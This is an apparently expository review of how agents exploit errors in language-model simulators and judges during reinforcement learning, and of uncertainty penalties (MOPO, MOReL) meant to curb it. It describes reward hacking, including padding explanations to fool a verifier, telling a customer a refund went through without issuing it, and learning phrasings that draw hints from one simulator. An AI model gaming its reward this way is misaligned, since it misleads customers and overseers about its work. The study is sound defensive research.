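# Uncertainty penalties and ensemble disagreement for language-model simulators and judges

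## What are language-model simulators and judges, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, gets a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Trials in the real world can be slow, costly or dangerous, so engineers often let the system practise in a simulation. When the task is carried out in text, as in answering customers or operating websites, a large language model can provide the simulation. It reads what the system just did and writes what happens next, and it can also assign the score. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, describes simulation by language models as the dominant way to deal with the cost of keeping real systems running for this training.

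Any model of the world is wrong somewhere, and a system trained to score highly against one tends to drift towards the errors that raise its score. Researchers in robotics and game playing ran into this problem well before language models served as simulators. One of their defences was to estimate how uncertain the model was in each situation and keep the system out of situations where the model had little training data.

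### A refund agent and its simulated customer

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the agent can look up orders and issue payments through the shop's refund system. The developers don't want to try out a half-trained agent on real customers with real money, so they have a language model play both the customer and the refund system.

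The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the conversation so far, the records in the refund system, and what the customer actually wants. The agent sees only part of it. An *action* is the agent's next move, either a message to the customer or a command to the refund system. The *reward* is a number for how well things went. The *policy* is the system being trained, and it chooses the actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of the interaction and the task to a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is itself a language model, and training adjusts its parameters.

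A *rollout* is a sequence of actions and simulated outcomes, each fed back as input to the next step. For example, a simulated customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number, and the language model makes one up. The agent looks up the order, and the language model, now simulating the refund system, invents a record with a delivery date twelve days ago. The agent issues the refund, and the simulated system confirms it. The kettle, order and database don't exist, but each invented detail, including any mistake, constrains what comes after it.

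A language model can act as a simulator or a judge. As a *simulator*, it receives a state and an action in text and writes what happens next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, writes this as ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), where the predicted next state ŝₜ₊₁ may be a web page, a terminal's output, a tool's reply or a user's answer. The survey treats simulated users separately from simulated software because people are variable, have preferences and often leave out important information. Developers can train a simulator on recorded interactions or prompt an existing model. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), the prompt contains the interaction so far, the tool specifications, a reference example and the required reply format.

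A language model acts as a *judge* when it scores an answer, an action or a simulated outcome. In the refund case, it reads the finished conversation and decides whether the agent served the customer and followed the shop's rule.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. A small open 8-billion-parameter model first invents a task from a list of tool names and parameters. The task includes a customer's personality, a goal, an opening request and the tool calls a good agent should make. The policy sees the tools and the conversation but not the goal or the expected calls. The same model then plays the user and the tools, and finally grades the whole conversation 1, 0 or −1. Tang and colleagues do not require the simulator to match reality in detail. They argue that an agent learning to query a weather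 service needs a sensible reply about Seattle far more than the true temperature there.

That argument holds only for some errors. A wrong delivery date doesn't harm the refund agent, which still has to read the date and apply the rule. But a simulated refund system that wrongly pays out on day 45 is harmful because it changes which behaviour earns the reward. When one model plays every role, including judge, the same gap in its knowledge can produce the false event and then a good grade for it.

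### Training in the simulator and looking ahead with it

Developers use simulators in two ways, and simulator errors cause different problems in each. One is to train the policy inside the simulator. For example, a developer might update an agent's parameters as it handles thousands of simulated refund requests, then deploy it without the simulator. The deployed agent keeps whatever behavior it learned from the simulator's errors.

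An agent can also use a simulator to look ahead during a real conversation. It proposes several next moves, the simulator writes the likely consequence of each, a judge scores the consequences, and the agent makes the top-scoring move. After the real customer answers, the agent plans again from that reply. A false prediction can still lead to a bad move, but the new plan doesn't build on it. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans this way for simulated machines, compared predicted with actual returns on one balancing task and found only small differences. It attributes this to looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. One task is weak evidence, but the explanation fits Li and colleagues' report that web agents' look-ahead gets worse the further it reaches.

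*Best-of-N* is an even simpler method that needs a judge but no simulator. A model drafts N candidate answers, and the agent keeps the one the judge scores highest.

### Offline learning and distribution shift

In *offline* learning, developers have a fixed set of recorded interactions and can't collect more. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical aim as a policy that goes straight into use, with no later stage where real experience could correct it. For example, the shop might fit a simulator to 50,000 logged conversations from its human staff. If the staff always entered an order number before issuing a refund, the logs contain no example of what the refund system does without one.

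A policy in training need not act as the staff did. Sooner or later it sends a refund command without the order number, and the simulator, which always produces some output, invents a reply. This is *distribution shift*, meaning that the policy has moved to inputs unlike those the developers used to fit the simulator. One attempt on the real system would return an error message, but offline, nothing corrects the invented reply. *RENEW* (2026) concludes that a policy planning inside any learned simulator will seek out these unreliable transitions.

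A prompted language model's original training data is an enormous body of text, and nobody can readily list which refund systems it covers, but distribution shift still occurs. Li and colleagues use the term "hallucination drift" for what happens when the agent reaches states the simulator wasn't trained on and the simulator's replies no longer match any real environment.

### Why the top score is usually too high

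A simulator's errors tend to favour the policy because of selection. Distribution shift explains where the simulator goes wrong, but by itself it could as easily lead the simulator to refuse refunds that the real system would grant.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. The top-scoring option has at least as high a score as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its score overstates its value by at least as much as the best option's score does. Which option is truly best does not depend on the scores, so its error averages zero. The top-scoring option's average overstatement is therefore at least zero, and in practice it is positive.

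The overstatement can be considerable, and it grows with the number of options the agent considers. Suppose the refund agent is choosing among several equally good ways to handle a complaint, and the judge's scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for this situation. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by 0.56 points with two options, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten.

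A judge's score overstates the winner's quality most when the candidates are equally good. For best-of-N selection with normally distributed scores, *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the expected overstatement as √(V(1 − λ)) · m_N, where V is the variance of the judge's error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten candidates and V = 1, the overstatement falls from 1.54 points when the candidates are equally good (λ = 0) to about 1.09 points when λ = 0.5. Half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is then real, so selection by a noisy judge still improves answers, but by less than the difference in scores.

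A single candidate can also produce the effect if the developers accept only changes that look like improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that truly lowers performance by one unit, measured with noise of one unit. Usually the change measures as harmful and is rejected. When it measures as an improvement and is accepted, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average.

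These results concern random noise, which rescoring would expose. A simulator that always confirms refunds without an order number is worse, because the error recurs each time the policy attempts such a refund, and training rewards the policy for doing so.

### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy or a search scores well because of errors in the simulator or judge, and not because it does the task well. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave a well-known early example. They trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a video game with monsters that shoot fireballs, and in some rollouts the agent moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. This trick did not exist in the real game. Similarly, a refund agent might learn to write "your refund has gone through" without issuing any command. The simulated customer would thank the agent,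 and the judge would give the conversation a high score even though no money had been refunded. Tang and colleagues' training set-up gives a negative reward to any conversation in which the agent calls no tool, which would catch this crude version.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first gets more reward in the simulator and the second gets more in reality. The paper applies the term only when this reversal comes from errors in predicting what happens next, and uses "reward hacking" when it comes from a faulty reward. When a language model is both simulator and judge, the two often occur together, and "model exploitation" can cover both.

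Its main theorem is that, given a rich enough set of policies, such as all those that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities, every simulator that ranks policies at all and ranks them differently from reality is exploitable. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it shows that a reversal exists, not that it is large or that training will lead to it. A second theorem limits the reversal's size. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, let H be the number of steps that effectively count, and let δ be the largest gap between the simulator's and the world's probabilities for what comes next. Rearranged to give the size of the reversal, the bound is H(H − 1)/(H − 1 + 1/δ). With δ at one percentage point, that allows a reversal of about 0.8 out of a possible 10 points over ten steps and about 50 out of a possible 100 over a hundred, so short rollouts are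 much safer. But δ is the largest gap over all states and actions, including the refund command that no log contains, and nobody knows how to measure it for free text.

The reward inside the simulation doesn't reveal the problem either. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained an agent for a ten-hero battle game in a learned model and tested it in the real game. The policy was learning to stop fighting as its real performance collapsed. Five measures from the simulated training barely tracked real wins, with no correlation above 0.37 in absolute value. These were simulated reward, experience and deaths, and two measures of the policy's own training. Kills and deaths in the real game tracked wins closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. None of the five training measures estimated the learned model's uncertainty.

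### Uncertainty, ensembles and calibration

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The shop simulator's predictions about refund commands without an order number have this kind of uncertainty, because a few logged attempts would show what the real system does.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the world itself. Two customers with the same broken kettle may send the same message, yet one accepts store credit and the other demands cash. More logs would improve the estimate of how likely each response is, but they wouldn't remove the chance. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the simulator may be wrong. A policy that avoided both kinds would learn not to ask customers open questions, because the answers naturally vary.

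An *ensemble* is a set of models of the same thing whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. The shop could fit five simulators to its logs, each from a different random start. All five have to reproduce the same behaviour in situations the logs cover densely, but they can differ in situations the logs don't cover, where one may confirm the refund while another returns an error.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, if a simulator gives a set of refund requests an 80 per cent chance of approval, the real system should approve about 80 per cent of them. Calibration is an average over a set of cases, so it can fail on a different set, such as the cases the policy reaches after training. It also does not guarantee good choices. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidate answers, the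 best of which has a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice between them is random and yields an average quality of about 0.74, even though the judge's scores may track quality well across questions.

A model's own uncertainty, or disagreement among models, might show where the simulation is unreliable. In the refund case, the simulator's replies to the missing order number might vary from one attempt to the next, or a second language model might contradict the first. Training could then subtract a penalty from the reward or end the rollout there. But language models learn from much the same text, so every available model may confirm the payment, leaving no disagreement to measure. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose individual biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

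## Do agents exploit language-model simulators and judges in practice?

Experiments designed to detect exploitation have found that agents exploit both simulators and judges. In other experiments, agents trained in simulation outperformed agents trained on the real system. The two groups of experiments differ in how long the agents trained, how varied the simulator's replies were, and whether its errors favoured the agent.

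### Training against a predictable customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained customer-service agents against a customer simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested them with a different model playing the customer. The set-up resembles the refund agent, except that the records sat in a real database that enforced the business's rules. The reward came from comparing the database with the correct final version, so an agent couldn't earn it just by telling the customer that a refund had gone through.

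The experiment compared two settings of the simulated customer's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.1, the model gives nearly the same reply each time to the same input, while at 1.0 its replies vary. Both agents started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues tested them on τ²-Bench, a set of retail, airline and telecom service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 simulating the customer.

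The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. On retail tasks, they peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it finished ahead.

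Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers out of DeepSeek-V3.2. For example, the refund agent might find a question that gets the simulated customer to give every detail of the order. At temperature 0.1 the question works almost every time, so training reinforces it strongly. At 1.0 it works less reliably, so training favours habits that succeed with many kinds of reply. Their suggestion would also explain why the scores rose before they fell. Early in training, the agent learns general skills, such as looking up the order first, and it learns the specialised tricks later.

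The evidence for such tricks is indirect, because it comes from the gap between scores with the two customers. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the test shows that the agent had specialised to one model's customers, but not how it would do with people. The result still matters for how developers test agents, because a test with the training simulator would have completely missed the problem that appeared with training at temperature 0.1. *LOGIGEN*'s main result is a success rate of 79.5 per cent on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7 per cent before training, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and the test. That training used temperature 1.0, the setting that transferred well.

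The low-temperature result also points to a weakness in penalties based on disagreement among repeated samples. If the simulated customer gives the same answer every time, the samples barely disagree, so the penalty would have little effect. Switching to a second model did expose the problem, but it might not have if GPT-4.1 had responded in the same way as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Simulated customers can make an agent look better than it is, even if the agent was never trained against them. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a user simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on 384,000 real conversations between people and assistants. Agents' success rates dropped sharply when it replaced a prompted GPT-4o, which had been an overly cooperative user.

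### How accurate the simulators are

A policy can only exploit errors the simulator makes, so it matters how often and where they occur. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in five text environments. They prompted existing models to predict the next state and also fine-tuned two small models on recorded interactions. The training data were 40,000 rollouts for each of the three simplest environments, 70,000 for a shopping site, and 160,000 single exchanges for a collection of software tools. A prediction counted as correct only if both the text and the success signal matched exactly.

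They then ran seven agents in the fine-tuned simulators and replayed the agents' actions in the real environments. The table gives the results for the simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B, with success rates averaged over the seven agents.

| Environment | Next state correct, best prompted model | Next state correct, fine-tuned | Success in simulator | Success when replayed | Success acting in the real environment |
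|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| TextWorld (text games) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% | – | – | – |

The TextWorld accuracies are conservative because different wordings can describe the same state. *From Word to World* summarises the replays with a consistency ratio, which is the success rate of the replays divided by the success rate in the real environment. The ratio is 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.91 for SciWorld, 0.92 for TextWorld and 0.67 for WebShop.

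The ratio can differ from the share of simulated successes that are genuine, since a replay can also succeed where the simulator reported failure. When an agent succeeded at every simulated task, that share is its success rate on replay. GPT-4o-mini won all its simulated TextWorld games, but only 69 per cent of the winning action sequences also won the real game. The figure was 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini won 97 per cent of games when it played the real version directly, so lack of skill doesn't explain its failed replays. In the shopping environment, GPT-4o-mini succeeded at 4.9 per cent of simulated tasks and 1.0 per cent of replayed ones, so at most about one in five of its simulated successes was genuine.

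Replaying is a harsh test because the agent can't react when the real environment differs from the simulated one. But the false successes appeared even though none of these agents had trained inside the simulator, and training there would add pressure to find them.

### Errors that the agent cannot see

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examined which transitions simulators get wrong. The benchmark has 400 tool calls from 167 simulated software environments. For each call, a model receives the full current records and the tool's code, then predicts both the visible reply and every change to the records. Running the code gives the correct answer, so no language model has to judge the result.

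All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the records almost perfectly when a call left them unchanged. When a call changed them, the models predicted the new records correctly in only 10 to 23 per cent of cases. Accuracy ranged across models from 36 to 72 per cent for calls with one change and from 0 to 4 per cent for calls with five.

The visible reply was often right even when the records were wrong. For four of the models, among calls with three or more changes where the predicted records were wrong, the reply still matched exactly in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. In the refund example, the simulated system might confirm a refund but fail to mark the order as refunded. The agent and a judge reading the conversation would both see the correct message. A second refund for the same kettle could then go through later in the rollout, and the agent would learn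 to ask for refunds twice.

The scoring is strict, and the models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have lowered their scores. One call that checks a login code changes five fields, including a timestamp of the moment of execution, which no model could have predicted. The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Most models handled a call that blocked ten consecutive calendar dates, because all ten changes follow one pattern. Fine-tuning helped only a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task got the records right in 45.3 per cent of all cases, against 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, and its accuracy was also close to zero at five changes.

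These results look far worse than the 99 per cent accuracies in *From Word to World*, but the two studies ran different tests. *From Word to World* scored only the text that the agent sees, after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of rollouts from the same environment. Liu and colleagues also scored the underlying records, in environments that the seven models had not been fine-tuned on. A simulator can therefore score well on the text that the agent sees and still be unreliable about information that the text omits.

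### Drift as the agent explores

Simulator accuracy also depends on which agent is acting. The simulators in *From Word to World* were fitted to GPT-4o rollouts and were less faithful for weaker agents, whose actions looked less like GPT-4o's. In one comparison on the science tasks, a simulator fitted to 4,000 GPT-4o rollouts had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Fitting it instead to 1,000 rollouts from each of four agents raised the ratio to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four.

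A policy's behaviour also changes during training, and Li and colleagues describe hallucination drift as a recurring failure when a language model serves as the environment throughout. Generating a fixed set of simulated rollouts in advance avoids some of this problem, because the policy's exploration no longer determines what the simulator has to predict. But the policy then learns only from the situations those rollouts cover.

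The survey describes several remedies, most of which give the language model less to invent. Some systems keep the environment's state in a database, so each tool call is a query with a checkable result. Others restrict the simulator to a narrow output format, such as web page code that a browser can display. A third approach retrains the simulator alongside the policy, sometimes mixing in real rollouts. Li and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for simulators that write free text.

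Real data can greatly improve a simulator when its errors have a single source. In the shopping environment, the simulator was worst at generating search results. Starting GPT-4o's rollouts from real search results raised its consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

### Judges tested against an exact answer

Language-model judges sometimes reward answers that sound convincing but have no content, and Zeng and colleagues cite a similar risk as a reason to base rewards on the state of the database instead. Researchers usually have no exact score to compare a judge with, so they can't easily measure how much damage a faulty one does. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact score in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*.

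The task is to explain an access policy's decisions. The policy is a list of rules that allows or blocks an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool requested, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program, the *oracle*, can work out every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the values of the other features. It is minimal if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee.

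A language model explains each decision by citing features. The explanation's precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Its recall R is the share it cites of the minimal reason it covers best. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or naming the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of verifier, each with one defect, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The oracle also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect the training. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. The table shows its final true score on 96 cases from policies not used in training, with two values where there were two runs.

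| Verifier used in training | Its defect | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, ignoring superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Checks coverage of a minimal reason, ignoring superfluous features | 0.692 |
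| Random noise | Misreads whether each feature was cited, with probability 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.821 (5%); 0.678, 0.648 (15%); 0.641 (30%) |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The clearest exploitation was of the sufficiency verifier. In the first run, its score for the trained model was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Citing every relevant feature guarantees a perfect sufficiency score, but with a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, the true score is only about 0.55. The recall-only verifier led to the same padding, with a verifier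 score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

The outcome-only verifier did harm in a different way, by giving almost every answer full marks because almost all of them named the right decision. The training method learns by comparing answers to the same question, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were no score differences to learn from. The model's explanations got slightly worse while its reported score stayed perfect.

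### Why optimistic errors did more damage

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier on a set of prepared explanations. They measured its *selection error* s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it was optimistic, giving scores above the true ones on average, or pessimistic, giving scores below them. In the original experiment, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

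loss ≈ β · s · u,

where u is the share of training steps that contained something to learn from. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3. For example, if a verifier prefers the worse explanation 20 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of steps carry a signal, the formula gives a loss of 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

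According to the paper, an optimistic verifier that misranks answers gives high scores to some bad behaviour, and training moves the model towards it. A pessimistic one gives low scores to some good behaviour, which wastes part of the training signal but doesn't reward bad behaviour. This supports choosing by cautious estimates, but it doesn't test an uncertainty penalty. The verifiers were pessimistic because of their defects, and nobody had lowered their scores where uncertainty was high.

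Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second base model and several training configurations. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic errors again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the size of this effect remains very uncertain, with a ratio of 3.2 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

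The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced performance by 0.218 points in the original experiment and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. Differences in numerical precision, number of trained parameters and length of training did not explain the gap. Starting ability did matter in one comparison. When the second base model, Phi-3.5-mini, received more preparatory training, the drop grew from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087, so a model may need some competence at a task before it can exploit the scoring.

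The team also tried the method on 14 real access policies. The tasks were so easy that even the exact verifier gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier caused measurable damage.

### Cases where simulation worked

Training against the language-model judge in the same study did no measurable harm. It ended at a true score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected harm, because the judge's scores at the start of training were well above the true ones. But the result fits their audit, which found a selection error of only 0.090 and scores that were slightly too low on average. The result comes from a single run, and the judge had the narrow task of identifying which features an explanation cited, not rating the explanation's quality.

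*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* compared an agent trained in a simulation of office software with one trained on the real software. In the simulation, the language model o4-mini generated the software's replies and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Both agents trained on tasks involving one application and were then tested on tasks involving two or three in the real benchmark, OfficeBench. The agent trained in simulation completed 64.7 per cent of the two-application tasks and 34.5 per cent of the three-application tasks, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 per cent for the agent trained on the real software.

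The paper attributes the advantage to better error messages. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message. The simulator explained the problem, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its plan. The simulator's messages didn't match the real software's, but they gave the agent accurate information about the task. The comparison covers one agent model and 64 training steps, whereas scores in *LOGIGEN* began to fall after about ten times as much training.

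The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, also found that agents trained with a simulator could outperform agents trained only in real environments. The team built its simulators from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including web search, command-line terminals and phone apps. It can instruct the simulator to create difficulties that are rare in reality. For example, a simulated search might return only part of the answer, so that the agent has to search again. The team credits these difficulties for the improvement over training only in real environments.

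A simulator can also help an agent that never trains in it. In WebShop, buying an item ends the task, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. *From Word to World* let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents improved. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with up to two checks per task, but only to 25.6 per cent with up to fifty. The paper suggests that repeated checks push the agent into unfamiliar behaviour. Selection could contribute too, since an agent that keeps checking until the simulator predicts success will sometimes act on a false prediction, much as best-of-N sampling can favour answers that a judge mistakenly scores highly.

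### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether an error raises the agent's reward seems to matter more than how many errors there are. The office simulator's invented explanations helped the agent learn without changing which actions solved the task. Qwen-AgentWorld's partial search results made success harder to reach, so an agent could gain nothing by seeking them out. With the padded explanations and the over-helpful customer, however, the error itself raised the reward, and the policy could produce it reliably.

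Variety in the simulator's output also helped. The office simulator ran at temperature 1.0, the setting at which *LOGIGEN*'s agent transferred well. *LOGIGEN* is the only one of these studies that varied the simulator's randomness while holding the rest of the training fixed, so variety is the best-supported explanation on the simulator side. The comparable evidence for judges comes from the verifier study, which held the task fixed and changed only the scoring.

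The difference in training length is more troubling. *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature agent kept improving with the unfamiliar customer for its first several hundred steps. If that experiment had stopped after 64 steps, it would probably have looked like another success for simulation. The office experiment may have avoided exploitation because its simulator was good enough, or it may have ended too early to find any. A longer run, with regular tests on the real software, would distinguish between these explanations.

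## How do uncertainty penalties and halting work in offline model-based reinforcement learning?

Stopping training early limits exploitation, but it also limits what the policy can learn. Two other methods keep the policy away from situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the simulator is uncertain, and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) ends the simulation at those points.

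Both groups worked with simulated robots. A state was a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the learned simulator predicted the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, still presents pessimism and uncertainty penalties as the usual way to handle a model's errors outside its training data.

### MOPO's penalty

MOPO starts with a fixed set of recorded transitions and trains a policy in four steps:

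1. Fit an ensemble of models to the recordings. Given a state and an action, each model outputs a normal distribution for the next state and reward, with a mean (its best guess) and a spread.
2. Pick a recorded state and let the current policy act from there for a few simulated steps. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble supplies each next state.
3. Replace each simulated reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a), where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
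4. Update the policy on a mixture of simulated and recorded transitions, then go back to step 2.

The rollouts are short so that errors have little time to build up.

In the main version of MOPO, u is the largest spread that any single ensemble member predicts, though accounts of the method, including the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, often describe it as disagreement among the members. That spread nominally measures chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas the penalty is meant for the model's ignorance. But Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the usual robot benchmarks contain no chance, so any spread a model predicts there reflects its ignorance. They replaced the ensemble with a single well-calibrated model that predicts each number in the next state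 from the numbers before it, and got better policies. Their reasoning doesn't apply to real customers, whose replies vary partly by chance.

### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

The *return* is the total reward over a rollout, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The *value* of a state is the policy's expected return from that state onwards in the real world.

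One wrong reply can change everything after it, so the gap between simulated and real return looks hard to analyse. Yu and colleagues split it into one-step errors. Suppose the simulator writes the first j replies in a refund conversation, and the real customer and refund system supply the rest. Call the expected return W(j). W(0) is the real return, and W(j) approaches the simulated return as j grows. W(j) and W(j + 1) differ only in the source of one reply, since both use the simulator before it and the real world after it. The effect of that reply depends on

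G(s, a) = expected value of the simulator's next state − expected value of the real next state.

Adding up all the one-step differences gives

J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = γ · E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where J_sim and J_real are the simulated and real returns of the policy π, and the average runs over rollouts in the simulator. An error counts only if it changes the value of what follows, so a harmless wrong delivery date contributes nothing, while a refund wrongly paid on day 45 contributes a positive amount.

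Nobody can compute G, because it depends on real values, but it has an upper limit. If rewards run from 0 to 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). G is then at most D(s, a)/(1 − γ), where D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world give to any set of next states. Now suppose that u(s, a) is at least D(s, a) at every state and action, and set λ = γ/(1 − γ). The penalty then removes at least as much as the simulator's errors could have added:

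J_real(π) ≥ J_sim(π) − λ · E[u(s₀, a₀) + γu(s₁, a₁) + …] = J_pen(π).

This lower bound holds for every policy, including one that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. If the penalised return J_pen is 40, the real return is at least 40.

A lower bound could still be uselessly low, so Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy is reasonably good. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u along π's simulated rollouts, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then, for every policy π,

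J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ·ε(π).

The real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π. The penalised return of π is λε(π) below its simulated return, which is at most λε(π) below its real return. The real return of π̂ is therefore at least that of π minus 2λε(π). If π is the policy the shop's staff followed, the simulator should be accurate along its rollouts, so ε(π) should be small and the trained agent should do about as well as the staff or better.

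The lower bound depends on several assumptions:

- The state contains everything that affects what happens next, including records that the agent can't see.
- The simulator assigns the correct reward, or u also covers errors in the reward. A language-model judge would need such an allowance.
- Rewards have known limits.
- u is at least as large as the simulator's error at every state and action that the policy can reach.
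- λ is large enough to convert an error in probabilities into a loss of return.
- Rollouts continue to the end of the task. In MOPO they stop after a few steps, and a learned estimate stands in for the rest.

The result about π̂ also requires training to find the best policy in the penalised simulator.

With γ = 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the entire maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ, and they acknowledge that their u has no theoretical guarantee. The proof shows why a penalty might work, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of any policy that MOPO produces.

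### MOReL's halt state

MOReL divides states and actions into known and unknown ones. In the theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between simulator and world is guaranteed to be at most some small α. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four models from different random starts, with the data in different orders. They compute

disc(s, a) = the largest distance between any two members' predicted next states

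and treat the pair as unknown if disc(s, a) exceeds a threshold. An unknown action sends the simulation to an artificial state called HALT. The policy can never leave HALT, and it receives a reward of −κ at every later step. In the main theorem, κ is the largest possible reward.

The theorem limits how far the return in this pessimistic simulator can exceed the real return. Ignoring errors in the starting state, and with rewards between −1 and 1, the excess is at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². This limit is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and α at one percentage point, the limit is 198, while returns can only range from −100 to 100. The limit is informative only when the simulator is far more accurate than that on the pairs marked as known.

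Halting can also lower MOReL's return, because the best real policy may pass through unknown states. The earlier it does so, the more return MOReL can lose. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case, since the recordings contain no information about what happens in those states.

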